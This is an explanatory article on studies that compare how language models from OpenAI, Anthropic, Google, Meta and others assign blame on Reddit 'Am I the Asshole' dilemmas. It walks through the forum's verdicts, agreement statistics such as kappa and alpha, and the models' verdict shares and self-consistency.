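# How language models from different developers assign blame on "Am I the Asshole" dilemmas

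## The forum, its five verdicts and how agreement is measured

"Am I the Asshole" (AITA, or r/AmItheAsshole) is a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Researchers first used its posts to study how people make moral judgements, and more recently to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a typical experiment, a researcher gives a model a post and the forum's five possible verdicts, and asks it to choose one and briefly explain why. Models from different developers often disagree about the same posts. Some nearly always clear the narrator (the person who wrote the post), some often blame the narrator, and some often blame everyone or no one.

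The set-up resembles how many people now use language models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) notes that people increasingly take everyday moral and interpersonal questions to these models. The model then has to judge the dilemma as the user presents it. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) uses AITA because its rules tie a long, messy story to one of a few fixed labels, which makes the judgments easy to count.

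### How a thread works

Marc Beaulac started the forum in 2013. According to WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA*, he wanted someone outside his social circle to judge an argument of his before he took it further, and the one person who replied told him he sounded right. The forum now has 2.8 million weekly visitors, according to moderator figures cited by Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*.

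The appendix to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) describes the procedure. The narrator writes a title that begins with "AITA", or with "WIBTA" ("Would I be the asshole") for something not yet done, and then tells the story in the first person. Other users comment, and anyone who wants to judge includes one of five tags. Readers vote comments up or down, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Eighteen hours after the post goes up, a bot labels it with the verdict from the highest-scored comment. The rules reserve downvotes for off-topic comments, so in principle readers show disagreement by upvoting other comments.

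One comment therefore stands for the whole community. Mellody, in *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus*, found that the top comment's verdict matched a score-weighted tally of all comments on 97% of posts, though both measures rest on the same votes, so any bias in the voting affects both. A smaller problem is that scores can change drastically after the eighteen hours, so a researcher who downloads the thread later may find a different comment on top from the one the bot used. "Reddit verdict" usually means the verdict in the highest-scored comment at the time of download, though some studies use the bot's label or the spread of all comments.

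### Five verdicts, two questions

In an invented post, a woman has promised to drive her brother to the airport at six in the morning. At ten the night before, home from a double shift, she texts him that she is too tired to drive safely and that he should book a taxi. He misses his flight, wants her to pay half of the new ticket, and tells their parents that she never keeps her word. Commenters could give any of the five verdicts.

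| Verdict | Narrator at fault? | Other party at fault? | A comment that could go with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA, "You're the Asshole" | Yes | No | He relied on a promise, and ten at night is too late to break it. Half the ticket is a fair request. |
| NTA, "Not the Asshole" | No | Yes | Driving exhausted is dangerous and he had eight hours to find a taxi. The bill and the complaint to the parents are out of line. |
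| ESH, "Everyone Sucks Here" | Yes | Yes | She should have phoned and helped him find a ride. He should have left the parents out of it. |
| NAH, "No Assholes Here" | No | No | She was right not to drive, and anyone would be upset about losing the money. |
| INFO | Open | Open | Did he see the text that night, and could he have got a taxi at that hour? |

The first four commenters accept the same facts and weigh them differently. Their verdicts are the four possible combinations of answers to two yes-or-no questions: whether the narrator is at fault, and whether the other party is. A commenter who votes INFO declines to answer either question until the narrator supplies missing information. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva make this structure explicit by renaming the verdicts Self At Fault, Other At Fault, All At Fault, No One At Fault and No Verdict. The new names also make it clear that NTA means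 the other party is at fault as well as that the narrator is not, which is easy to miss in the forum's own wording. A commenter who thinks neither the sister nor the brother did anything wrong should therefore answer NAH.

Because YTA and ESH both answer yes to the question about the narrator, adding them gives the narrator-blaming rate:

narrator-blaming rate = (posts judged YTA + posts judged ESH) / all posts judged

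Many studies, including Chen and colleagues' and *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2022), merge the labels into this two-way split. The split still shows whether a judge blames the narrator, which is presumably what the narrator most wants to know, but it loses how the judge treats the other party, which matters for comparing models. A model that answers YTA on 30% of posts and never ESH has the same narrator-blaming rate as a model that answers ESH on 30% and never YTA, but the first blames only the narrator in those posts, while the second blames both sides. The full verdict distribution, the share of posts that get each of the five verdicts, distinguishes the two models.

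Researchers must also decide whether to count INFO verdicts when calculating how often a judge blames the narrator. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026), a study of human commenters, excludes INFO comments. Excluding them barely changes the rate for a judge that seldom answers INFO. But if a model answers INFO on 20% of posts and blames the narrator on 40%, excluding the INFO posts raises its blame rate from 40% to 50%.

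### Reddit as a yardstick

Most of the experiments compare models with Reddit as well as with each other, so it matters who gives Reddit's verdicts and which dilemmas they judge. People choose whether to comment and vote, and *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* warns that those who do represent neither the general population nor Reddit's users as a whole. Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe Reddit's users as overwhelmingly young, more often male, liberal or libertarian, and more educated than the broader population. They assume that AITA's users are similar, though they also say that the mix can vary a good deal from forum to forum. A model that agrees closely with Reddit may simply share this group's outlook. The moderators also ban posts about violence, revenge, reproductive autonomy and conflicts with large social groups, so even perfect agreement would leave out many of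 the more serious dilemmas.

The narrator also picks the details, and the brother in the example never gets to give his version. Sachdeva and van Nuenen add that people who feel wronged are more likely to post than people who have done something plainly immoral, and they think this partly explains why most posts end up as NTA. The verdicts alone are not enough to determine how much of the lean toward NTA comes from narrators who were blameless and how much from narrators who tell the story well.

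A comment's votes also depend on when it appears. *Talking to the crowd* (2015) found that early comments on Reddit are more likely to reach high scores. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found the same in peer-support forums for mental health, even though comments from the first half hour were of lower quality than those from the next half hour. Neither study looked at AITA in particular, but the pattern probably holds there too, because the eventual top comment appears, on average, about 15 minutes after the post.

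Voters do not always favour comments that agree with the verdicts already posted. Mellody analysed some 6.8 million comments on AITA posts from 2022, comparing the scores of comments that agreed with the consensus when they appeared with the scores of those that disagreed. When the consensus was very strong, dissenting comments scored about 22% lower than agreeing ones, but when it was of average strength, they scored about 30% higher. In both cases a comment's score depended on what other people had already written, so the votes are not independent judgements of the post.

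Chen and colleagues tested such influence in a randomised experiment. They gave 2,159 people two AITA dilemmas each, asked for a verdict and a confidence rating, and then asked again. In the control group, people changed their verdict or became less sure of it in 5.3% of judgements. The figure was 15.9% among people who had seen what share of AITA commenters agreed and disagreed with them, although they had read no arguments. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, report a result that seems to conflict with this. In more than 6,000 threads, commenters who arrived after the majority verdict became public tended not to conform to it, although they kept to its broadly positive or negative direction. The bot has already set the label by that point, so we can learn little from their finding about how the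 label comes about.

A thread's final label also hides the minority verdicts in its comments. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) counted verdicts in about 1.26 million comments. NTA accounted for 57% of them, YTA for 30%, NAH for 7% and ESH for 6%, so roughly 36% of comments blamed the narrator. In the 97,000 posts of *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, the final verdict blamed the narrator in about 25%. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but the lower figure for final verdicts makes sense, since a thread that splits 65 to 35 in the narrator's favour will usually end with a label that clears the narrator.

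The lean towards NTA complicates scoring a model against Reddit. NTA is the Reddit verdict on about three-quarters of posts in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's sample, so a model that always answered NTA would match Reddit that often without reading the posts.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

The share of posts on which two judges give the same verdict is their raw agreement. It is easy to understand and, with verdicts this lopsided, easy to misread. Cohen's kappa corrects it for the agreement that the two judges' verdict rates would produce by chance:

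kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the two judges' rates for each verdict and adding the products. Suppose two models each answer NTA on 80% of posts and YTA on 20%, and they agree on 70% of posts. If each gave verdicts at these rates regardless of the post, both would answer NTA on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of posts and both would answer YTA on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Although the two models have identical verdict distributions and agree on most posts, knowing one model's verdict on a post barely helps predict the other's.

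The same raw agreement can give a much higher kappa when the verdicts are evenly spread. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva selected posts so that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had given YTA, NTA, ESH and NAH equally often. They then put those posts to four models under differently structured prompts. Verdicts under the structured prompts matched 67.6% of the time, slightly less than in the invented example, but kappa was 0.55. Those two figures imply that chance agreement was about 28%.

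Merging verdicts also affects measured agreement. In the same study, two people independently read 100 free-form answers from models and sorted them into the five verdicts. They agreed on 66.1% of the answers (kappa 0.57), and most of their disagreements were between ESH and YTA or between NAH and INFO. When the only question was whether the answer blamed the narrator, agreement rose to 88.7% and kappa to 0.76.

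Krippendorff's alpha is the other common measure. It can handle more than two sets of verdicts at once, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen use it both to compare models and to measure a model's self-consistency, that is, how often the model repeats its own verdict when asked again. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Kappa and alpha differ in what they expect from chance. Kappa keeps each judge's own verdict rates. Alpha puts all the verdicts into one pool and asks how often two random draws from the pool would differ. (The full formula has a small-sample correction that makes no practical difference with thousands of posts.)

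Suppose Reddit answers NTA on 80% of posts and YTA on 20%, and a model answers YTA on all of them. They agree on 20% of posts. Chance agreement for kappa is also 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 20%, so kappa is 0, which is a sensible score for a model that ignores the posts. Alpha pools both sets of verdicts, which gives 40% NTA and 60% YTA. Two random draws from that pool differ 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, but Reddit and the model disagree on 80% of posts, so alpha is 1 − 0.80/0.48, or about −0.67.

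Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe an alpha below zero as "systematic disagreement". The disagreement in this example is large, but it arises because the model gives every post the same verdict, not because it judges individual posts in the opposite way to Reddit. A model that always answered NTA would also fail to distinguish between posts, but its alpha would be about −0.11 because its verdicts would match Reddit's more often. Two judges could each answer NTA on half of the posts and YTA on the other half, and agree on only 20% of them. Their verdict rates would be the same, but they would tend to judge individual posts in opposite ways. Their alpha would be −0.6, close to that of the model that always answers YTA. Their kappa would also be −0.6, while that model's is 0. Readers therefore need either kappa or the two verdict distributions to tell which kind of disagreement a strongly negative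 alpha reflects.

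## Seven models on 10,826 posts from 2022 and 2023

Sachdeva and van Nuenen made the first broad comparison of models from different developers on AITA posts. They released it in January 2025, and it appeared at FAccT 2025, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Its models were already old. The paper notes that GPT-4o and o1 had overtaken the two OpenAI models it used, and that Google, Anthropic and Meta had also released newer models. Several more generations have followed, so the figures are weak evidence about the chatbots people use today. The study is still worth examining in detail because later work reuses its method and because it gives every model's full verdict distribution for every run, so readers can check several of its claims.

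### Design

The posts date from October 2022 to March 2023. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose them so that they would not be in the models' training data, since a model trained on a thread might repeat the community's verdict from memory. They left out some newer and cheaper models for the same reason.

The seven models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude Haiku from Anthropic, PaLM 2 Bison and Gemma 7B from Google, Llama 2 7B from Meta, and Mistral 7B from Mistral AI. The three models labelled "7B" are small, with seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger open models such as Llama 2 70B required more computing power than was available. Meta and Mistral AI are each represented only by a small model, so the data can't separate the effect of the developer from the effect of size.

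Every model received the same instructions, which describe the model as a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas, name the forum, define the five verdicts, and ask for one verdict and a one-paragraph explanation. The unedited post follows. The definition of NTA states that the other party is to blame. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reused these instructions almost word for word in 2026.

The required format puts the verdict before the explanation. Language models write from beginning to end, so the verdict can influence the written explanation but not the other way around. This matters for the moral themes discussed later.

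Each model judged all the posts three times, except GPT-4, which judged them twice because of the cost. The models refused to judge fewer than 0.1% of the posts.

### Verdict shares

The table shows the percentage of posts that received each verdict in each model's first run, alongside the Reddit verdicts. The last column is the sum of YTA and ESH.

| Judge | NTA | YTA | NAH | ESH | INFO | Narrator-blaming rate |
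|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 76.4 | 17.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 75.0 | 12.7 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 18.4 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 11.8 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0 | 9.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3 | 31.3 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 2.4 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 24.5 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | 39.4 | 35.5 | 11.3 | 41.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.5 | 79.3 | 15.1 | 5.1 | 0 | 84.4 |

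GPT-4's row differs from the study's main text, which says GPT-4 answers NAH on 0.06% of posts and ESH on 0.05%. Together with 75% NTA and 12.7% YTA, those figures add up to only about 88%, which would leave roughly an eighth of the posts without a verdict. The appendix gives 6.5% NAH and 5.7% ESH for the first run and 6.1% and 5.2% for the second, and with those figures both runs add up to 100% within rounding. The main text probably gives the proportions 0.06 and 0.05 with a percent sign added by mistake. This error affects the study's conclusion that GPT-4 uses NAH and ESH markedly less than Reddit does. On the appendix figures, GPT-4 used each of them about three times as often as Reddit.

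Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 judged the narrator not at fault (NTA) on 87% and 88% of posts, both higher shares than Reddit's. The two models must have agreed on NTA for at least 75% of posts, even if they never gave other verdicts on the same post.

Llama 2 did nearly the reverse. It answered YTA on 79% of posts and NTA on about one in 200. It blamed the other party, by answering either NTA or ESH, on under 6% of posts, compared with 78.5% for Reddit. Blaming the narrator so often and the other party so rarely would be an odd moral outlook.

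A weak grasp of the task is at least as likely an explanation. For example, the instructions always list YTA first, so a small model may be favouring the first option. Sachdeva and van Nuenen worry mainly about the models' explanations for these verdicts. They fear that a model can make a reasonable-sounding case from an exaggerated reading of a post, and that someone who sees only the model's answer cannot notice the exaggeration.

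Mistral blamed exactly one party on only about 14% of posts. It answered NAH on 39%, ESH on 36% and INFO on 11%. The authors found that its explanations dwelt on whether "asshole" was a fair word for either person. On the forum the word is just a conventional way of assigning fault, but Mistral seems to have taken it literally. That could well explain the NAH verdicts. It is less convincing for ESH, because a model that avoids the word as too harsh should be even less likely to apply it to both people. The authors suggest trying forums such as r/AmIWrong, where similar conflicts come up without the insult.

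GPT-3.5, Mistral and Gemma blamed the narrator at almost the same rate, around 40%, but differed in how often they also blamed the other side. When GPT-3.5 blamed the narrator, it blamed the narrator alone about three times out of four. Mistral did so about one time in seven. Gemma usually blamed both sides, and it almost never found that nobody was at fault.

### One post, four verdicts

Models can disagree on a particular post in ways that overall verdict shares do not show. Sachdeva and van Nuenen give one example in full, a short post about a sister who wanted support, in which the narrator mentions Plan B, an emergency contraceptive pill. The seven models gave it four different verdicts, although Sachdeva and van Nuenen count five in their text.

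Most of the models described the conflict as a tension between the sister's wish for support and the opportunity for growth, but they reached different verdicts. They gave different weight to the same two considerations, much as the commenters did in the airport example. For this post, at least, the split does not seem to come from some models misunderstanding the argument.

The Reddit commenter based the whole judgement on the pill. Most of the models inferred nothing from it about the sister's emotional state, although a reader might well take it as a sign that she was frightened or in a hurry. The authors call the models' analysis cursory and find it concerning because people may act on such advice. But this is one post, which they chose because it was short and the models disagreed about it. On most posts, between three and five of the seven models gave the same verdict.

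### Agreement between models and within them

Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured post-by-post agreement by calculating Krippendorff's alpha for every pair of judges. Of the models, GPT-4 agreed most with Reddit, at 0.34. Its agreement with GPT-3.5 was 0.31, and was similar with Claude Haiku and PaLM 2. GPT-3.5 agreed much less with those two, at 0.13 and 0.14. Gemma's alpha was near zero with most of the others. Llama 2 and Mistral had negative values with every other model, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen attribute to the two models' unusual verdict shares.

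The paper does not specify which version of alpha it uses. Under the ordinary version, which treats any two different verdicts as equally far apart, Mistral's agreement with Reddit must have been negative too. Mistral's and Reddit's verdict shares overlap so little that the two could have matched on at most about 20% of posts, below the roughly 27% expected by chance.

If GPT-4's 0.34 is the ordinary version of alpha, GPT-4 matched the Reddit verdict on about 74% of posts. A judge that always answered NTA would have matched slightly more often, on 76.4%. That judge's alpha would be about −0.10, however, so GPT-4 was clearly responding to what the posts contained.

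The next comparison is between a model and itself. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may give a different verdict when asked the same thing again. If randomness of this kind explained most of the disagreement between models, two runs of one model would disagree about as much as two different models do. They disagreed much less:

| Model | Self-consistency (alpha across runs) |
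|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.37 |

Claude Haiku and GPT-4 each nearly always gave the same answer when rerun, yet their agreement with each other was only around 0.3. Chance variation between runs cannot explain a gap that large, so the models must differ in some consistent way. Sachdeva and van Nuenen suggest that the causes are training data, training choices and the methods developers use to shape a model's behaviour, but their data cannot separate these causes. OpenAI's two models also differ from each other, as do Google's, so the developer alone does not explain the differences.

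The inference is weaker for the less consistent models. A model that often changes its own verdict cannot agree closely with another model, even if the two lean the same way on every post. A rough upper limit for the agreement between two models is the square root of the product of their self-consistencies. For GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku, this is √(0.60 × 0.89), or about 0.73, far above the observed 0.13. For Gemma and Llama 2, it is only about 0.39, so much of the low agreement involving those two could be noise.

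Alpha also falls when two judges use the verdicts at different rates, as the earlier example of the judge that always answers YTA showed. This lowers agreement between models but barely affects self-consistency, because two runs of one model have almost identical rates. GPT-3.5 blamed the narrator on 42% of posts and Claude Haiku on 12%, so some of their disagreement must come from that difference alone. The difference is real and stable, but it may mean that GPT-3.5 was stricter overall rather than that the two models had different ideas about which narrators behaved worst.

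Each model's share for every verdict changed by less than one percentage point between runs, including for Llama 2 and Gemma. Llama 2 answered YTA on 79.3%, 79.5% and 79.5% of posts, but the posts on which it gave a different verdict changed a good deal from one run to the next. We can therefore be more confident about how often each small model blames narrators than about its verdict on any given post. All of these runs used the same instructions, so we can't tell from them whether the leanings would persist if the wording changed.

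### Seven votes and the comment thread

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also treated the seven models as a panel and compared its votes with the verdicts in the whole comment thread, rather than with the single Reddit verdict used in the earlier analyses. For each post, they used a text search to find the verdicts in comments that replied directly to the narrator, then calculated the share of comments with each of the verdicts NTA, YTA, NAH and ESH. They left out INFO because it was too rare.

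They then analyzed each verdict separately. For YTA, they grouped the posts by how many of the seven models had answered YTA, from none to all seven, and averaged the share of YTA comments in each group. The average share rose with the number of models. NTA followed the same pattern. For both verdicts, the share rose fastest between three and five models and slowly at either end. The shares for NAH and ESH also rose, except at six and seven models, where there were very few posts.

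This can be true even though agreement between pairs of models is low, as an invented example shows. Suppose that posts come in eight equally common grades, from grade 1, where the narrator behaved well, to grade 8, where the narrator behaved terribly. Seven judges rank the posts identically but differ in strictness. The strictest answers YTA from grade 2 upwards, the next from grade 3, and so on to the most lenient, who answers YTA only at grade 8. Each judge answers NTA for all lower grades.

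The strictest and the most lenient judge disagree on grades 2 to 7, which is 75% of posts. Half of their combined verdicts are YTA and half are NTA, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ 50% of the time, and their alpha is 1 − 0.75/0.50 = −0.5. A negative alpha is usually interpreted as systematic disagreement. Yet the number of YTA votes across the panel rises by one with each grade, from none at grade 1 to seven at grade 8. If commenters also blame worse behaviour more often, the panel's count will closely follow the share of YTA comments.

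The real models are less orderly than this, but counting their votes has the same advantage. A model's general strictness affects its votes on all posts, so it has little effect on which posts get the most YTA votes. One-off errors by individual models also tend to cancel out, especially in averages over many posts.

Most of the information in the seven votes probably comes from the five models other than Llama 2 and Mistral. Llama 2 answered YTA so often that a single YTA vote carries little information, which may be why the YTA curve starts out flat. A post can get six NTA votes only if Llama 2 or Mistral casts one of them, and those two gave NTA so rarely that this can have happened on at most about 8% of posts. The larger, proprietary models also dominate the paper's count of which models joined the most popular verdict.

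They repeated the analysis using multiple runs of a single model as the panel. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2, verdicts that the model gave in more runs were generally also given by a larger share of commenters. So when one of these models gave different verdicts across runs, commenters tended to be divided too, and some of the apparent noise in the model's verdicts reflects close cases. Llama 2 and Gemma showed no clear pattern of this kind.

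Sachdeva and van Nuenen conclude that a group of models can reproduce the consensus of Redditors. That is a little stronger than the evidence, because a curve of averages does not show how often the panel would get an individual thread right. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues compared models' judgements with the full spread of human judgements on 1,618 real dilemmas, and found that the models reproduced the human judgements only where people largely agreed. A panel may therefore identify clear cases well but still be a poor guide to how opinion divides on contested ones.

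### Moral themes in the explanations

The models also differed in how they justified their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared the vocabulary of explanations written for the same post, on a scale from 0 (no shared wording) to 1 (identical use of words). Pairs of models scored between 0.25 and 0.40, while models paired with Reddit scored between 0.13 and 0.15. Claude Haiku was the most repetitive, scoring 0.68 between its own runs.

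Models can word the same moral reasoning differently, so Sachdeva and van Nuenen also looked for moral themes in the explanations. They took the themes from *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025), which sorted 369,161 AITA posts into 29 types of dilemma and grouped the types under six themes. They trained a classifier for each theme on posts labelled in that project, then ran the classifiers on the explanations. For each model, they compared how often it gave a given verdict when its explanation included a theme and when it did not.

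| Theme | What it covers | How it went with the models' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and Proportionality | Unfair procedures or shares, failing to repay a favour, over- or underreacting | More NTA for most models; 15% more for GPT-4 |
| Feelings | Excessive, misplaced or missing emotion | Much less NTA for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku |
| Harm and Offense | Harm that someone intends, causes by accident, allows or risks | Less NTA for every model except Llama 2 |
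| Honesty | Lying, concealing, cheating, betraying secrets, telling hurtful truths | Little difference |
| Relational Obligation | What people in a relationship may expect of each other, including kept promises | Little difference, except for a few models such as GPT-3.5 and Gemma |
| Social Norms | Rudeness, theft, breaches of privacy, passing judgement on others | Slightly more YTA, by 5% to 10% |

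Feelings had the largest effect. Claude Haiku answered NTA nearly 30% less often when its explanation invoked them. The paper's definition leaves it unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative fall, but either reading puts Claude Haiku at roughly 60% NTA in those cases, since its overall NTA share was 87% and models seldom invoked feelings. Reddit commenters also cleared narrators much less often when they wrote about feelings, and they brought feelings up more than the models did. The models appealed to fairness more than Reddit commenters did, and fairness usually went with clearing the narrator. PaLM 2 relied less on harm than the other models did, and more on what people in a relationship owe each other.

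These results are weak evidence that concern for feelings leads Claude Haiku to blame narrators, because the model wrote its verdict before its explanation, and an explanation of why a narrator was wrong will naturally mention the person who got hurt. When the researchers looked for the themes in the posts instead of the explanations, the results for fairness and harm were in the same direction, but the effects in general were smaller or not statistically significant.

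Yudkin and colleagues measured how harshly commenters judged posts on each theme. On average, 31% of the weighted votes blamed the narrator, and the figure was barely higher for posts about feelings, at 31.6%. Of the four themes for which they give figures, honesty drew the most blame, at 35.7%, although it made little difference to the models' verdicts. This is only a hint that honesty affects the models' verdicts less than people's, because Yudkin and colleagues measured the content of posts, while the seven-model study measured the content of explanations.

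The classifiers are another source of doubt. They were trained on posts by narrators but applied to explanations by models, which are shorter and written in a very different style. The paper describes their accuracy on a small sample of these explanations as high but gives no figure.

Among Reddit commenters, the share of YTA verdicts rose from about 10% to 25% as the number of themes in an explanation went up. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 showed a similarly clear rise, while GPT-3.5 and Mistral showed one only at three or four themes. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemma showed no noticeable trend. GPT-4's verdicts were still the closest to Reddit's, so a model can apparently come near to Reddit's verdicts without justifying them the way commenters do.

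Sachdeva and van Nuenen point out that the link between a theme and a verdict depends partly on who tells the story, which a better classifier would not change. If the other person in a conflict had written the post, fairness would probably still be at stake, but the right verdict would change from YTA to NTA. They propose rewriting dilemmas from the other party's side and asking a model to judge both versions, though someone would have to decide which details the other party would have included.

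## GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judging 1,000 contested posts independently

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Sachdeva and van Nuenen next compared three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their main aim was to find out what happens when models debate a post with each other, but they also had each model judge every post alone as a baseline. In one of the debate formats, the models gave their opening verdicts at the same time, before either could read the other's. Both sets of verdicts are independent, so they can be compared in the same way as those in the seven-model study.

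This study has appeared under several titles, but the versions count as one piece of evidence. Sachdeva and van Nuenen released it in October 2025 and gave it its present title when they revised it in 2026. A version for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, is called *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*.

Unlike the seven-model study, this one doesn't use a very small open model to represent any developer. But Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, so a difference between Gemini and the other two may still be partly due to size. The models are also several generations old, and the paper warns that its findings may not carry over to their successors, which it names as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

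### Selecting the most divided threads

Sachdeva and van Nuenen started with 3,272 posts from January to March 2025. They dropped deleted posts, posts about the forum itself and posts under 1,000 characters, and they cut any "edit" or "update" the narrator had added. For each remaining post, they collected up to 100 comments that replied directly to the narrator and identified each comment's verdict with a text search or, where that failed, a small language model.

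They then measured how divided each thread was by its entropy. If p is the share of comments that give a particular verdict, then

entropy = − sum of (p × log₂ p) over the five verdicts

Entropy is 0 when all commenters agree and rises as their verdicts spread out. A thread with 90% NTA and 10% YTA scores 0.47, an even split between NTA and YTA scores 1, and a thread with 40% NTA, 30% YTA, 20% ESH and 10% NAH scores 1.85. Sachdeva and van Nuenen kept the 1,000 posts with the highest scores.

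"Contested" therefore has a slightly unusual meaning here. Entropy tends to be higher when commenters use many different verdicts, so a thread with 70% NTA and 10% each of YTA, ESH and NAH scores 1.36, more than an even split between NTA and YTA, which most people would call more contested. Entropy also doesn't account for similarities between verdicts. Commenters who divide evenly between NTA and NAH all think the narrator did nothing wrong, but their thread scores the same as one split evenly between NTA and YTA. The 1,000 posts are also nearly a third of those collected, so some of them may have had a fairly clear majority.

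In the seven-model study, Reddit blamed the narrator on 19% of a much more ordinary set of posts. That figure is not a suitable baseline here, because these posts were chosen for disagreement among commenters. The difference in posts makes it equally risky to compare old and new models from the same developer. Claude Haiku answered NTA on 87% of the earlier posts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on about 52% of these. Anthropic's models may have become stricter, or these posts may be harder to judge in the narrator's favour, and the two studies don't distinguish between these explanations. The three new models can be compared with each other because they all judged the same posts.

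### Verdicts without a debate partner

For the solo runs, Sachdeva and van Nuenen used instructions very close to those of the seven-model study. Each model judged all 1,000 posts three times. The table shows the percentage of posts that received each verdict.

| Model and run | NTA | YTA | NAH | ESH | INFO | Narrator-blaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, run 1 | 77.1 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 14.6 |
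| GPT-4.1, run 2 | 76.3 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4.1, run 3 | 75.3 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 15.3 |
| **GPT-4.1, average** | 76.2 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 0.2 | 14.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run 1 | 51.3 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 18.6 | 0.2 | 33.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run 2 | 52.7 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 17.4 | 0.2 | 32.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run 3 | 50.8 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 19.1 | 0.2 | 34.3 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, average** | 51.6 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 18.4 | 0.2 | 33.5 |
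| Gemini 2.0 Flash, run 1 | 26.5 | 38.7 | 9.7 | 24.9 | 0.2 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, run 2 | 27.1 | 38.9 | 9.4 | 24.4 | 0.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, run 3 | 26.3 | 39.7 | 9.5 | 24.3 | 0.2 | 64.0 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash, average** | 26.6 | 39.1 | 9.5 | 24.5 | 0.2 | 63.6 |

Claude blamed the narrator more than twice as often as GPT-4.1 did, a gap of 19 percentage points. Gemini blamed the narrator nearly twice as often as Claude did, a gap of 30 points. Each model's rate changed by at most two points between runs, so chance variation can't account for these gaps.

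GPT-4.1 sided with the narrator on about three posts in four, even though commenters had disagreed more about these posts than about the rest. When it blamed the narrator, it usually blamed the other party too, with ESH making up about 61% of those verdicts. It blamed the narrator alone on about one post in 17.

GPT-4.1 and Claude could both be severe. In one post the paper reproduces, a 17-year-old has learned that his father has a 30-year-old daughter from a college relationship. He refuses to take part in her next visit with her small child and suggests that she is after his father's money. Both models opened their debate on this post with YTA ("You're the Asshole"). GPT-4.1 accepted that his discomfort was valid but objected to how he expressed it, by making accusations and withdrawing from the family. Claude pointed out that the father had offered the money himself, out of guilt.

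Claude used NTA, YTA and ESH at rates between those of the other two models. It cleared the narrator and blamed the other party (NTA) on about half of the posts, and divided the rest fairly evenly among ESH, YTA and NAH. It found that neither party had behaved badly (NAH) on about 15% of posts, more than either of the other models.

Gemini had the highest shares of both YTA and ESH, and was the only one of the three to blame the narrator more often than the other party. GPT-4.1 blamed the other party (NTA or ESH) on 85% of posts, Claude on 70% and Gemini on 51%. The more often a model blamed the narrator, the less often it blamed the other party, so Gemini was not simply harsher on everyone.

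The split between YTA and ESH should be interpreted with some caution because the instructions define ESH as both parties being at fault and YTA as the narrator being at fault, without saying that YTA means the other party is blameless. A model could reasonably answer YTA when it thinks the narrator is mostly to blame and the other party slightly so. The narrator-blaming rate avoids this problem because it counts both verdicts.

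Each model answered INFO on exactly two posts in every run. These may well have been the same two posts, perhaps ones with something missing from the text. INFO was so rare that including or excluding it makes no difference to the rates.

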